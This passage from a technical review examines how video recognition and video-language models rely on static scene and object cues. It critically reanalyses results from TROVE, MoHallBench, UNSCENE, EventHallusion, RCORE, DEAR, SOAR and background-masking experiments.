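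Every pair of a cluster C and a class y then gets two scores. The error contribution score is the accuracy that the model loses on the class when the cluster is present:

ECS = (accuracy on clips of y without C) − (accuracy on clips of y with C).

A clip counts as having C if at least one of its frames is in the cluster.

The static bias score estimates whether the model relies on the cue. The program takes the cluster's frames from those clips of y that the model got wrong and gives the model the motionless sequence made from each. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to the same wrong label it chose for the full clip. With n such frames,

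SBS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

If a task requires motion evidence, a model that answers confidently without any motion is probably using a static cue. The TROVE score is the sum of the two, and the program ranks each class's clusters by this sum.

Suppose there are 25 clips of "swinging on something", and trees appear in 10 of them. The model gets 4 of these 10 right (40%) and 12 of the other 15 (80%), so the error contribution score is 0.40. The six misclassified clips contribute one tree frame each, and the model gives its wrong labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the motionless versions. Adding the average of these probabilities, 0.50, to the error contribution score gives a TROVE score of 0.90. The table compares the trees with two other invented clusters.

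| Cluster | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | ECS | SBS | TROVE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Blurred frames | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Close-ups of faces | 65% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Blur lowers accuracy as much as trees do, but it ranks much lower because the model assigns low confidence to its wrong answers when it receives only a blurred frame. Adding the scores has a weakness, since faces rank just below trees even though they barely lower accuracy.

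### Tests on models with known biases

Varma and colleagues tested TROVE on their 101 moving-circle models, whose static biases they knew. Each method ranked pictures for the direction on which the cue caused errors. The table shows the percentage of the top ten that contained the cue.

| Method | Red background | Red square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.7% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
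| George | 45.5% | 45.0% | 46.2% |
| Domino | 48.6% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| Distilling Failures | 62.9% | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Confidence | 61.0% | 97.8% | 58.5% |
| TROVE | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |

George, Domino and Distilling Failures were designed to find model errors on single images. They rank whole sequences, so the researchers listed each sequence's frames in chronological order. This puts the three methods at a disadvantage when only some frames contain the cue. "Confidence" ranks individual frames by the model's confidence on each, and it does as well as TROVE on the red square. TROVE's reported 28.6% improvement over Confidence is relative and corresponds to about 22 percentage points.

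An ablation, which removes part of a method to see how much it matters, gave 76.2% with the static bias score alone and 99.1% with both scores. The researchers did not test the error contribution score alone because, they argued, it would not target static biases. We therefore know that measuring the loss of accuracy helps, but not whether the static bias score adds anything. The static bias score might add little here, because the researchers had selected the 101 models for losing more than 20 points when the cue was present.

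All 101 models also had a bias, so the test does not measure how often TROVE would report a bias in a model that has none. It does show that TROVE can retrieve pictures of one prominent cue.

### What the search finds in Kinetics-400

Varma and colleagues then applied TROVE to six temporal vision-language models, using part of the Kinetics-400 validation set and eight frames per clip. They counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. To exclude weak results, they required an error contribution score of at least 0.1 and a static bias score of at least 0.0025, the chance of guessing correctly among 400 classes.

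The search found between 36 and 116 static biases per temporal model, with a mean of 84.5. It found a mean of 134.5 in four non-temporal models, which encode each frame separately and average the results.

| Model | Uses information across frames | Biases found |
|---|---|---|
| X-CLIP-L/14 | Yes | 36 |
| X-CLIP-B/16 | Yes | 66 |
| X-CLIP-B/32 | Yes | 81 |
| VideoCLIP-XL | Yes | 104 |
| ViCLIP, two sizes | Yes | 104 and 116 |
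| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | No | 92 |
| CLIP-RN50 | No | 111 |
| SigLIP | No | 140 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/32 | No | 195 |

The two ViCLIP counts share a row because the paper's appendix lists both under the smaller version, ViCLIP-B, though one must belong to the larger ViCLIP-L. The average is 84.5 either way, but the claim that larger models have fewer biases than smaller ones in the same family holds for ViCLIP only if the larger model has 104. The X-CLIP and CLIP counts fit the claim.

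A model with fewer biases does not necessarily rely less on static cues. Varma and colleagues note that larger models also make fewer errors overall, and a model with few errors has fewer chances to lose 10 points on a class. This may also partly explain the difference between temporal and non-temporal models. Their bias counts overlap, since CLIP-ViT-L/14 has fewer biases than three of the temporal models.

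TROVE can also find few biases in a model that makes very many errors. On Something-Something, VideoCLIP-XL had the right label among its top five for only 18.1% of clips, and TROVE found just 14 biases. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's design, which makes static cues less useful, and to the model's general difficulty with the task. But if a model is nearly always wrong on a class, its accuracy can't fall much further when a cue appears, so TROVE could miss a strong bias there.

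Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since the program compares a great many pairs of clusters and classes. In the clips held back for testing, VideoCLIP-XL's 20 highest-ranked features appeared in only 89 clips of the classes they affected, an average of about 4.5 per feature. If the groups used in the search were about as small, a single clip could change the accuracy by more than 20 points.

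#### Babies, trees and swimming pools

To check individual findings, a person named the feature that the frames in a cluster shared. An object detector then marked the clips of the affected class that contained that feature. The table shows how much accuracy dropped on the marked clips.

| Model | Affected class | Static cue | Loss in percentage points | Frequent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
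| VideoCLIP-XL | Sticking tongue out | Babies | 15.4 | Baby waking up, carrying baby |
| ViCLIP-L | Sticking tongue out | Babies | 27.9 | Baby waking up |
| ViCLIP-B | Pushing cart | Children with toys | 23.3 | Crawling baby, crying baby |
| VideoCLIP-XL | Swinging on something | Trees | 16.7 | Climbing tree |
| ViCLIP-L | Somersaulting | Swimming pools | 13.5 | Springboard diving, jumping into pool |

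As with the swapped backgrounds, the wrong answers are better evidence than the losses, because they often name classes that match the cue.

The models' confidence on motionless clips is less informative. When VideoCLIP-XL was given single frames from misclassified swinging clips, its average confidence was about 43% for frames with trees, far above chance. But its average for frames without trees was within about 3 points of that. The model evidently gives confident answers to still frames in general, so its confidence doesn't show that trees in particular caused the errors.

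Some of these errors may not be real. Varma and colleagues point out that "springboard diving" may correctly describe a clip labelled "somersaulting", and suggest that their method could also help find labelling mistakes. A clip of a baby sticking out its tongue while someone carries it is a similar case.

They repeated the search on Kinetics-600, a larger version of the dataset, and the pairing of trees with "swinging on something" ranked first for VideoCLIP-XL. This is weak confirmation because Kinetics-600 includes most of Kinetics-400. The search also found a new link between trampolines and errors on "backflip (human)".

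Two classes, "sneezing" and "cracking neck", were among the affected classes for all six temporal models, while 185 classes were affected for none. Static bias is one possible reason. Another is that both actions are brief. Eight frames from a ten-second clip are more than a second apart, so they could easily miss a sneeze and leave the model with only the surroundings to classify.

#### Severe pneumonia on a chest X-ray

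TROVE also works on medical images. BioViL-T, a model for chest X-rays, classifies pneumonia as improving or worsening from two images of a patient. TROVE found a cluster of images with signs of severe pneumonia, such as opacities in both lungs, medical devices and low lung volumes. When these signs were present, BioViL-T's accuracy on improving patients was 16.7 percentage points lower.

The model may have learned to predict "worsening" when it detects severe disease, but severity in one image does not determine the direction of change. A patient can have severe pneumonia in both X-rays and still be better in the second.

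However, severe disease in the later image is some evidence against improvement, while severe disease in the earlier image leaves more room for it, and the reported comparison does not separate these cases. Devices and low lung volumes may also make the images harder to compare. Because there are only two classes, the model can only misclassify "improving" as "worsening", so the direction of the errors cannot show whether they come from a static shortcut or from this difficulty.

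### Repairing the errors with new prompts

A vision-language model compares a clip with texts called prompts, and changing these prompts can change its answer without retraining. Varma and colleagues used CoOp, which learns a prompt's vectors from labelled examples instead of using human-written words. For each of the 20 highest-ranked clusters, they learned a prompt from clips with a frame in that cluster. A new clip with a frame in one of these clusters gets that cluster's prompt, and any other clip gets the standard one.

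The results below cover only test clips that contain one of the 20 features. The "other classes" column is calculated from the reported accuracies and clip counts.

| Model | Affected classes | Other classes | All clips with the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% → 94.4% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 82.2% → 86.7% |
| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% → 95.8% | 77.0% → 75.4% | 73.4% → 77.7% |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% → 96.9% | 77.9% → 78.6% | 77.1% → 80.7% |

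The headline gain of "up to 111%" is ViCLIP-B's relative improvement on the affected classes, from 45.3% to 95.8%. These classes make up only 11% to 13% of the clips in the table. Over all clips with the features, the models improve by 3.6 to 4.5 percentage points, and two of the three become slightly worse on the other classes.

VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on the other classes drops more if only its first answer counts. It fell from about 61% to 56%, while accuracy on the affected classes rose from 18.0% to 61.8%. By the same measure, ViCLIP-B improved on the other classes and ViCLIP-L stayed the same.

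The new prompts may raise the score of "swinging on something" whenever trees are in view, which would replace one shortcut with another instead of making the models rely more on motion. The result on Something-Something makes this more plausible, because VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on the affected classes rose from 7.3% to 97.6% although its video encoder had not changed. Learning prompts for randomly chosen clusters would be a useful comparison. If the gains were similar, they would come from the extra labelled examples and not from finding the right cues.

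### Misleading questions for video language models

Researchers can ask a video language model directly whether an action took place. They call its answer a hallucination when it describes something the video does not show. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors with 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions. Two parts of the test concern static cues, with questions about actions that usually go with an object or scene in the clip but do not take place in that clip.

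#### Choosing a tempting wrong action

The researchers counted how often actions occur with objects and scenes in Charades, a dataset of everyday activities at home. For an object o and a verb v, the conditional probability P(v | o) is the share of interactions with o that involve v. Of the 543 labelled interactions with a refrigerator, 306 involve opening it, so P(open | refrigerator) is about 56%.

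A high probability may only mean that the verb is common everywhere. If people held something in 40% of all interactions and held cups in 40% of interactions with cups, the cup would say nothing about holding. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability given the object with the overall probability:

PMI(o, v) = log(P(v | o)/P(v)).

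In the invented cup example, PMI is log(0.4/0.4), or 0. For opening a refrigerator, it is about 2.2. If the logarithm is natural, this means opening is about nine times as common with refrigerators as it is in general. The same formulas apply to scenes. Cooking makes up only 4% of the labelled actions in kitchens, but its PMI is 1.8 because it is much rarer elsewhere.

A misleading pair has a high conditional probability and a positive PMI, but the action is absent from the clip. For objects, the selected clips also show one of the less common actions for that object. For example, a clip of someone washing a window could come with a question about looking out of it.

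#### Results for ten models

All ten models are openly available and have 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each action, Chen and colleagues asked whether the video shows it and whether the video shows no one doing it. The table averages the scores on these two questions, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Object: action present | Object: action absent | Scene: action present | Scene: action absent |
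|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 83.6% | 38.7% | 91.7% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-Video | 84.5% | 30.0% | 89.1% | 46.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 70.3% | 41.5% | 77.9% | 49.8% |
| Molmo 2 | 85.0% | 40.7% | 91.2% | 57.0% |
| Perception-LM | 79.8% | 50.8% | 86.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.7% | 28.0% | 90.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 76.2% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 74.5% | 50.5% | 88.6% | 61.3% |
| Tarsier2 | 84.0% | 35.8% | 90.9% | 56.0% |
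| VideoLLaMA 3 | 89.9% | 29.5% | 92.0% | 52.0% |

Every model did much better on actions that were present. On average, the models were correct on about 81% of present actions and 38% of absent ones in the object questions, and on about 88% and 53% in the scene questions.

Part of the gap comes from how models respond to the wording. On object questions about absent actions, Qwen2.5-VL answered 76.1% of the plain questions correctly but only 0.2% of the reversed ones. Its average is therefore low mostly because it struggled with questions about "no one" doing something. Qwen3-VL's scores, 54.0% and 41.9%, are closer together and easier to interpret.

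The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. The options in the object questions were the real action, the misleading one, a random action with the same object that was absent from the video, and "None of these". All ten models chose the misleading action more often than the random one, on average 21.7% of the time versus 11.3%. In the scene questions, the averages were 14.7% and 5.4%. When the models make errors, they therefore do seem to favor actions that commonly occur with the object or scene.

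When Chen and colleagues increased the number of frames for Qwen3-VL from 2 to 32, the model recognised many more of the actions present in the videos but kept choosing the misleading action about 30% of the time.

#### Stronger associations and common actions

If a learned association causes the errors, a stronger association should cause more of them. Qwen3-VL's results fit this prediction when strength is measured by conditional probability. In the object questions, its accuracy on absent actions fell from 57.3% for the least probable pairs to 22.9% for the most probable. In the scene questions, it fell from 66.2% to 48.6%. The percentages suggest that each object group had only about 48 clips, but the fall is large.

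PMI gives the opposite result. Among object pairs with a high conditional probability, accuracy on absent actions was 67.3% when PMI was high, 21.9% when it was intermediate and 30.3% when it was low. The model therefore made fewer errors on the actions most specific to the object, and more on actions such as picking up or putting down, which occur with almost any object.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models need stronger visual evidence to predict specific actions than common ones, which are easy to assume. If so, many of the errors come from how common an action is overall, which is closer to class imbalance than to co-occurrence imbalance. Some of the common actions the models predicted, such as picking up a cup, may also have happened but not been labeled.

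#### The same scene without the action

Another part of MoHallBench comes closer to a controlled comparison. It uses pairs of manually checked clips from the same original video, with nearly the same background, person and objects, but with the action in only one clip. For the clip without the action, the options were the missing action, two random actions and "None of these". Qwen3-VL chose the missing action in 78.6% of cases and "None of these" in 20.4%. For Molmo 2, the figures were 93.5% and 2.8%.

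These models can name an action without seeing it. However, the format may exaggerate the problem, because the missing action was the only one that suited the scene, and some models rarely choose "None of these" in any test.

Errors can also follow from motion. In another set of questions, the researchers cut sports clips before the final step, such as a diver entering the water, and asked whether it had happened. Qwen3-VL was right 80.4% of the time when it saw the first 10% of a dive, but only 0.5% of the time when it saw the first 70%. If the pool and the diving board were enough to cause the error, the model should have made it as often on the shortest clips. Instead, the model seems to assume that a movement was completed once it has seen most of it, or to infer this from the diver's pose in the air.

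### Unusual places and rare events

Two earlier tests use videos chosen because they conflict with what usually happens. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced UNSCENE in *MASH-VLM*, with 719 videos of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 videos of scenes without people. They gave GPT-4-turbo only a text label for the scene or the action and asked for likely matches. For a basketball court, it suggested actions such as dunking, and the test asks whether these happen in a video of someone kicking a ball on the court. A model has to say yes to the true label and no to the suggested one, so random answers would score 25% and always answering "yes" would score 0%.

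For actions in unusual places, the five existing models scored between 5.8% and 44.4%. The lowest score, from Video-ChatGPT, probably comes more from its tendency to say yes than from the scene. Bae and colleagues also tested their own model, MASH-VLM, which limits how information about space and time mixes inside the language model. It averaged 57.9% over all the questions, compared with 41.3% for the best existing model, but it scored 38.4% on actions in unusual places, lower than two of the existing models. Its higher average came from naming the scene correctly and not inventing actions in empty scenes.

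*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate errors caused by language alone from those caused by links between images and text. Its benchmark has 400 videos and 711 questions, although *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), which uses it, counts 397 videos. Some videos show ordinary events and come with a question about a different, common event. Others show events that three annotators agreed were rare. In one example, two models stated that a girl was riding a bicycle because a person and a bicycle were in view.

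Seven of the eight open models were less accurate on videos that showed a rare event throughout than on ordinary videos with a misleading question. VILA, the best of them on the rare events, scored 53.5% on those videos and 83.3% on the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that familiar objects and scenes add to the errors, but the two groups contain different videos, and rare events may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that commercial models did much better than the open ones.

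### Do the cues cause the errors?

A loss of accuracy when a cue is present can arise even if the model ignores the cue. Suppose a model recognises swinging in 90% of clips filmed from nearby and 40% of clips filmed from a distance, whether or not there are trees. If 80% of the clips with trees are distant, its accuracy on them is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%.

If only 20% of the clips without trees are distant, the model's accuracy on the clips without trees is 80%. TROVE would give trees an error contribution score of 0.30, although removing them would change nothing. Checking the clips with an object detector would not help, because the check compares the same two groups.

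Comparing clips filmed from similar distances would rule out this explanation but could leave others, such as lighting or the person's age. Replacing the background of the same clip, as in the tests with altered videos, holds all of these constant. Searching ordinary clips is therefore a good way to find candidates for such a test.

A simpler check is to compare how often the model answers "climbing tree" with and without trees present, among clips that show neither climbing nor swinging. If trees cause the errors, this answer should be more common with trees present in many classes. TROVE's static bias score does not test this directly, because it averages the model's confidence in its wrong answers regardless of what they are.

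Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors of video language models to events and pairings that are common in the training data. To judge how common a pairing is, MoHallBench uses counts from Charades, UNSCENE uses GPT-4-turbo's guesses, and EventHallusion uses annotators' judgement. These are probably reasonable substitutes for the tested models' training data when the pairing is like refrigerators and kitchens, which should often appear together in most datasets. They are less reasonable for pairings that depend on how people filmed or described a particular collection. Molmo 2 and Perception-LM come with open training data, so researchers could count the pairings there and see whether those counts predict the errors better than the counts from Charades do.

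## Combinations and classes absent from training

Researchers who build their own training sets know which combinations of verb and object those sets contain. They can leave out chosen combinations, or whole classes, and test the model on them. Errors on a new class are still hard to interpret, because the model may have relied on a familiar but misleading cue, or it may never have learned what the class looks like.

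### Known verbs with new objects

In 2020, Materzynska, Xiao and colleagues introduced Something-Else, an early benchmark of this kind. It rearranges Something-Something so that the test clips pair actions with objects that did not appear with them in training. They also proposed a network that models how objects interact over space and time, so that it would depend less on what the objects look like.

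A later dataset, Sth-com, draws on both collections. Ahn and colleagues, who found below-chance verb accuracy in their 4 by 4 experiment, used it to look for the same kind of error on a full-sized benchmark. They also built a second dataset, EK100-com, from first-person kitchen videos.

| | Sth-com | EK100-com |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | about 79,000 | about 71,000 |
| Verbs | 161 | 81 |
| Objects | 248 | 216 |
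| Possible pairs | 39,928 | 17,496 |
| Pairs with any clips (label coverage) | 12.8% | 7.5% |

Coverage of 100% is not a realistic goal, since many possible pairs, such as pouring a knife, make no sense. But the coverage figures also include pairs reserved for testing, so training sets contain even fewer. The EK100-com training set has 1,133 pairs, or 6.5% of those possible.

#### Which answers the test allows

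Earlier studies used a closed-world test, in which a model may choose only among pairs that occur somewhere in the dataset. If its highest score goes to "close window" and no clip shows that pair, the test skips this answer and takes the next one. This hides some errors and relies on knowing in advance which pairs will come up. Earlier studies also often added a constant to the scores of all unseen pairs and chose that constant using the test labels.

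Ahn and colleagues instead use an open-world test, which scores every possible pair and adds no constant. This can change which model looks better. In the closed-world test, a 2024 model called C2C and a 2025 model by Jung and colleagues are almost tied, with harmonic means of 42.8% and 42.6%. The harmonic mean combines accuracy on seen and unseen pairs, and is low if either is low. In the open-world test, C2C correctly labels 30.1% of the clips with unseen pairs, compared with 25.3% for the other model.

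#### Errors that return to training pairs

Two ratios describe what a model answers when it gets an unseen pair wrong:

False Seen Prediction = (errors that name a training pair)/(all errors on unseen pairs)

False Co-occurrence Prediction = (errors that name a frequent training pair)/(all errors on unseen pairs)

A training pair is "frequent" if its number of clips is more than one standard deviation above the average for training pairs.

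While C2C trained on Sth-com, the first ratio rose from 53% to 63%, the second rose from 26% to 29%, and the gap between its accuracy on seen and unseen pairs widened. Training pairs make up less than 12.8% of the possible answers, so the first ratio would be much lower if errors were spread evenly over all pairs. In a large share of these errors, the model named the right object but the wrong verb.

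Ahn and colleagues also compare accuracy on whole pairs with the product of the accuracies on verbs and objects. On unseen pairs, C2C got 54.4% of verbs and 56.1% of objects right. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get 30.5% of the pairs right, and it got 30.1%. This 0.4-point shortfall is weak evidence that recognising the object led the model to the wrong verb, because it is so small and becomes a slight surplus when every pair counts equally instead of every clip. The ratios above are better evidence.

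A high False Seen Prediction doesn't prove that the model inferred the verb from the object. Ordinary training never rewards a high score for an unseen verb-object pair, so a model may learn to favour all the pairs it was trained on, whatever the clip shows.

#### Closing a drawer

The Sth-com training set includes the pair "opening drawer" but not "closing drawer". C2C misclassified 60 of about 87 test clips of closing drawers. It labelled 31 of them "opening drawer", more than the 27 it classified correctly.

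Those 31 clips make up 52% of the errors. The paper's text gives 36%, which doesn't match the counts in its table. That figure probably comes from a neighbouring column, where opening accounts for 36.8% of the training clips with drawers.

A model might confuse opening with closing because the two look alike in any single frame. In the kitchen dataset, training lacks "put" for some objects and "take" for others, so errors can be compared in both directions. C2C labelled 81 clips of "put knife" as "take knife", and 70 clips of "take plate" as "put plate". Both wrong labels were pairs seen in training, so a general preference for one of the verbs can't explain the errors. However, a model that could not tell the two movements apart, and defaulted to the pair it knew, would make the same errors. They may therefore reflect poor motion recognition as much as the object overriding the motion.

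In another kitchen example, C2C misclassified 94 clips of "shake hand", 38 of them as "turn-off tap". The correct label doesn't include a tap, but people presumably shake water off their hands near one, and about 94% of the training clips for "turn-off" involve a tap.

Some errors have little to do with shortcuts. C2C's most common wrong answer for "squeezing plastic bag" was "squeezing bag". For clips labeled "covering something with something" and "paper", which Ahn and colleagues left out of their list, the model often named a pencil as the object. Nearly all of these clips did show someone covering a pencil with paper. The ten worst pairs on their list account for only 9.5% of all errors on unseen pairs in Sth-com, so they don't show how common the problem is.

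#### RCORE: new pairs and reversed frames

Ahn and colleagues propose a remedy called RCORE, which adds two parts to training. One creates artificial examples of missing pairs. For example, it takes a clip of someone closing a box and blends a still frame of a drawer into the regions that move most. The label becomes a mixture of "closing box" and "closing drawer", with at most half the weight on the new pair. An extra penalty applies if a frequent training pair that shares only the verb or only the object, perhaps "opening drawer", scores too high:

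penalty = max(0, score of frequent pair − score of new pair + 0.5).

If the frequent pair scores 2.0 and the new pair 1.8, the penalty is 0.7. It falls to zero only when the new pair scores at least 0.5 higher than the frequent pair.

The training loss normally compares the correct answer with the other training pairs. Including every possible pair would be harmful because each ordinary clip would lower the scores of almost all the pairs absent from training. RCORE therefore adds only the artificial pairs in the current batch of clips to the comparison.

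The other part concerns the order of frames. In C2C, the features used to predict the verb barely changed when the frames were reversed. The cosine similarity between the forward and reversed features was 0.92, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). RCORE trains the model to make these features differ, and to spread its probability evenly over the verbs when the frames are shuffled. The similarity fell to −0.79.

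The training directly rewards both that fall and RCORE's larger loss of accuracy on shuffled clips, so neither is evidence of better motion recognition. Accuracy on ordinary clips is a fairer test. The table gives results for two underlying networks, CLIP and InternVideo2, the second of which had already been trained on videos.

| Dataset and network | Model | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Verbs in unseen pairs |
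|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com, CLIP | C2C | 46.3% | 30.1% | 54.4% |
| Sth-com, CLIP | RCORE | 45.0% | 33.9% | 59.0% |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | C2C | 51.5% | 39.5% | 63.3% |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | RCORE | 50.2% | 44.0% | 66.7% |
| EK100-com, CLIP | C2C | 42.7% | 21.6% | 49.6% |
| EK100-com, CLIP | RCORE | 39.7% | 28.4% | 54.3% |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | C2C | 47.3% | 30.3% | 57.0% |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | RCORE | 41.0% | 37.3% | 59.8% |

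RCORE was better on unseen pairs and worse on seen pairs in all four comparisons. The tradeoff was steepest in the last comparison, where RCORE gained 7.0 points on unseen pairs and lost 6.3 on seen pairs. With those differences, C2C would be more accurate overall if unseen pairs made up less than about 47% of the clips. They make up 56% of this test set, but a camera in an ordinary kitchen would probably record mostly seen pairs.

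In that comparison, accuracy on unseen pairs rose more for objects (3.7 points) than for verbs (2.8 points). On Sth-com with CLIP, however, nearly all the improvement was in verbs, which fits the claim that RCORE weakens the link from object to verb.

Separate tests of each part on Sth-com's validation clips suggest a similar division. Training on frame order alone raised accuracy on unseen pairs by 3.8 points. The artificial pairs alone raised it by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy on seen pairs by 4.2. Using both raised accuracy on unseen pairs by 5.0 points.

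#### Adding a constant

Adding a constant to C2C's scores for all unseen pairs is much simpler than RCORE and gives some of the same benefit. Ahn and colleagues tested this on Sth-com, choosing the constant on validation clips instead of test clips. With CLIP, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 30.1% to 34.0%, within a tenth of a point of RCORE's. With InternVideo2, the constant achieved about 70% of RCORE's gain.

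A constant can't improve motion recognition, so many of C2C's errors must have come from a general preference for known pairs. In those cases, the model already ranked the correct answer highest among the unseen pairs.

When both used CLIP, RCORE was still more accurate on seen pairs than C2C with the constant, at 45.0% against 42.1%. It also recognised more verbs in unseen pairs, at 59.0% against 56.6%. Adding the constant to C2C therefore achieves only about half of RCORE's improvement on verbs. Ahn and colleagues report this comparison only for Sth-com, so the constant might also explain much of RCORE's larger gain on EK100-com.

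### Unknown actions in familiar scenes

An open-set model usually flags unknown actions by estimating its uncertainty about each clip and rejecting clips whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Scene shortcuts can make this estimate too high or too low.

Two methods, DEAR (2021) and SOAR (2023), use evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each known class. With K classes and total evidence E, the uncertainty is

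u = K/(K + E).

It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The invented example below has four known classes, including "golf swing", and assumes that evidence from the scene is added to evidence from the movement.

| Clip | Evidence from the scene | Evidence from the movement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf swing on a golf course | 30 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Picnic on a golf course (unknown action) | 30 | 0 | 0.12 |
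| Golf swing in a living room | 0 | 6 | 0.40 |

With a limit of 0.2, the model accepts the picnic as a golf swing and rejects the real swing in the living room. Changing the limit can't correct both errors, because any limit high enough to accept the indoor swing also accepts the picnic. To correct both, the model has to rely less on the scene.

#### DEAR

DEAR, the method in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, penalizes the model during training for being uncertain about correct answers or certain about wrong ones. To address static bias, it also adds two branches to the network. One receives the frame features in shuffled order, and the other processes them with filters that don't extend through time, so neither can make normal use of motion. Training pushes the main branch's features to be statistically independent of those of the extra branches, which are not used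 in testing.

The researchers trained on UCF101 and used clips from HMDB51 or Moments in Time as unknown actions. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is normally the chance that a random unknown clip gets a higher uncertainty than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%. With one video network and HMDB51 as the unknown set, the AUC was 77.1% without the penalty or the extra branches, 77.5% with the penalty alone and 79.2% with both. The improvement was small, and most of it came from the extra branches.

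These branches had a larger effect on Mimetics, the collection of mimed actions. A model trained on ten Kinetics classes recognised 26.6% of the mimed versions without the branches and 34.4% with them, while its accuracy on Kinetics stayed at 91.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 128 clips, which would make the gain ten clips. All ten classes were in the training data, so the test measures whether the model recognises familiar actions in unusual settings, not whether it rejects new ones.

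The unknown action that DEAR most often mistook for a known one was "shoot ball", which it usually labelled "archery". *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* attributes this to large areas of grass in both. That is plausible, but people may also raise their arms in both actions, and the researchers did not test the explanation by changing the background. They also left a few overlapping classes in the known and unknown sets, so some apparent errors may be correct answers.

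#### SOAR and the distance between scenes

Zhai and colleagues tested the role of the scene more directly before proposing SOAR. They used a scene-recognition network to measure each test clip's distance from the most similar scene in the training set, then sorted the clips into 20 groups by this distance. For every method they tested, the AUC fell when clips of known actions had less familiar scenes and the unknown clips stayed the same. The AUC rose when they varied the unknown clips instead and those had less familiar scenes.

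The groups contain different clips, so scenery may not be the only cause. Unknown actions filmed in familiar places may also resemble known actions more closely. For example, an unfamiliar racket sport on a tennis court would be hard to reject even for a model that ignored the court.

SOAR is designed to remove scene information from the model's features. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the background from these features, and trains the main network to make that reconstruction harder. The decoder's target is the median of each pixel over several frames, which leaves out most things that move. SOAR also trains the main network in the same way against a classifier that predicts the type of scene.

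Making the whole video hard to reconstruct raised the AUC on Moments in Time only from 91.7% to 92.1%, probably because it also removed information about motion. Doing this only for the background raised the AUC to 94.1%, and adding the scene classifier raised it to 94.6%.

The table shows Zhai and colleagues' own measurements. The baseline is evidential learning without SOAR's additions. MC Dropout estimates uncertainty by repeating a prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

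| Method | AUC, HMDB51 unknown | AUC, Moments in Time unknown | Accuracy on ten Mimetics classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.6% | 91.7% | 25.3% |
| MC Dropout | 86.1% | 93.7% | not reported |
| DEAR | 87.1% | 93.5% | 34.6% |
| SOAR | 88.1% | 94.6% | 37.2% |

The AUCs are not comparable with those in the DEAR paper, where the same version of DEAR scored 77.1% on HMDB51. Zhai and colleagues explain that the DEAR paper computed the AUC after reducing each prediction to "known" or "unknown", while their own calculation used the full range of uncertainty.

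MC Dropout does slightly better than DEAR on Moments in Time without trying to reduce static bias, so a higher AUC is weak evidence of less reliance on the scene. A more relevant test measures how AUC changes with scene distance. The slope was 35% smaller for SOAR than for the baseline when the known clips varied, and 49% smaller when the unknown clips varied. The scene still affected SOAR's decisions, but considerably less than it affected the baseline's.

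### Naming a class without labelled examples

A static cue can help in zero-shot recognition, where the model has to identify the new class. A model that has learned from captions to recognise violins may correctly classify a clip as "playing violin" without training on any labelled clips of the action.

Fukuzawa and colleagues trained CLIP-based models on 350 Kinetics classes and tested them on Kinetics and Mimetics clips from the other 50. During training, they covered the background of some clips with a random plain colour. They also tested the models on Kinetics clips with either the person or the background hidden. The results below are for ViFi-CLIP.

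| Training clips with hidden backgrounds | Kinetics, whole clip | Kinetics, person hidden | Kinetics, background hidden | Mimetics, whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 61.6% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Half | 73.6% | 61.4% | 38.0% | 17.7% |
| Two thirds | 72.4% | 61.2% | 42.5% | 19.3% |
| All | 67.6% | 55.6% | 41.7% | 18.9% |

With ordinary training, ViFi-CLIP kept 83% of its accuracy on the new classes when the person was hidden, and 26% when only the person was visible. The surroundings, including any objects, are therefore enough for the model to identify many actions that had no labelled examples.

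Fukuzawa and colleagues conclude that hiding backgrounds in training stops models from depending on them too much, but the table only partly supports this. When two thirds of the training clips had hidden backgrounds, accuracy more than doubled when only the people were visible, but fell by just 0.3 points when only the surroundings were visible. The model had learned to use the person better and could still use the background almost as well as before. Some of the improvement on people alone may also come from practice with plain-coloured frames, which do not appear in ordinary training clips.

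The gain on Mimetics is more convincing because those clips are unedited. It is 2.6 points in the paper's table but 1.56 in the text. But ViFi-CLIP processes each frame separately and averages the results, so the order of the frames doesn't affect its answer. Whatever it learned about people must come from cues such as posture, not from the order of their movements.

The object is the more important cue on Something-Something, so completely hiding everything except the person would often hide the action. For example, "Putting something onto something" depends on how the objects move. Fukuzawa and colleagues therefore covered objects in one colour and the background in another, which removes the objects' texture but keeps their shape and position. Using this on half the training clips raised the accuracy of another model, ActionCLIP, on new classes from 5.8% to 8.1%, but lowered ViFi-CLIP's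 from 9.6% to 9.1%.

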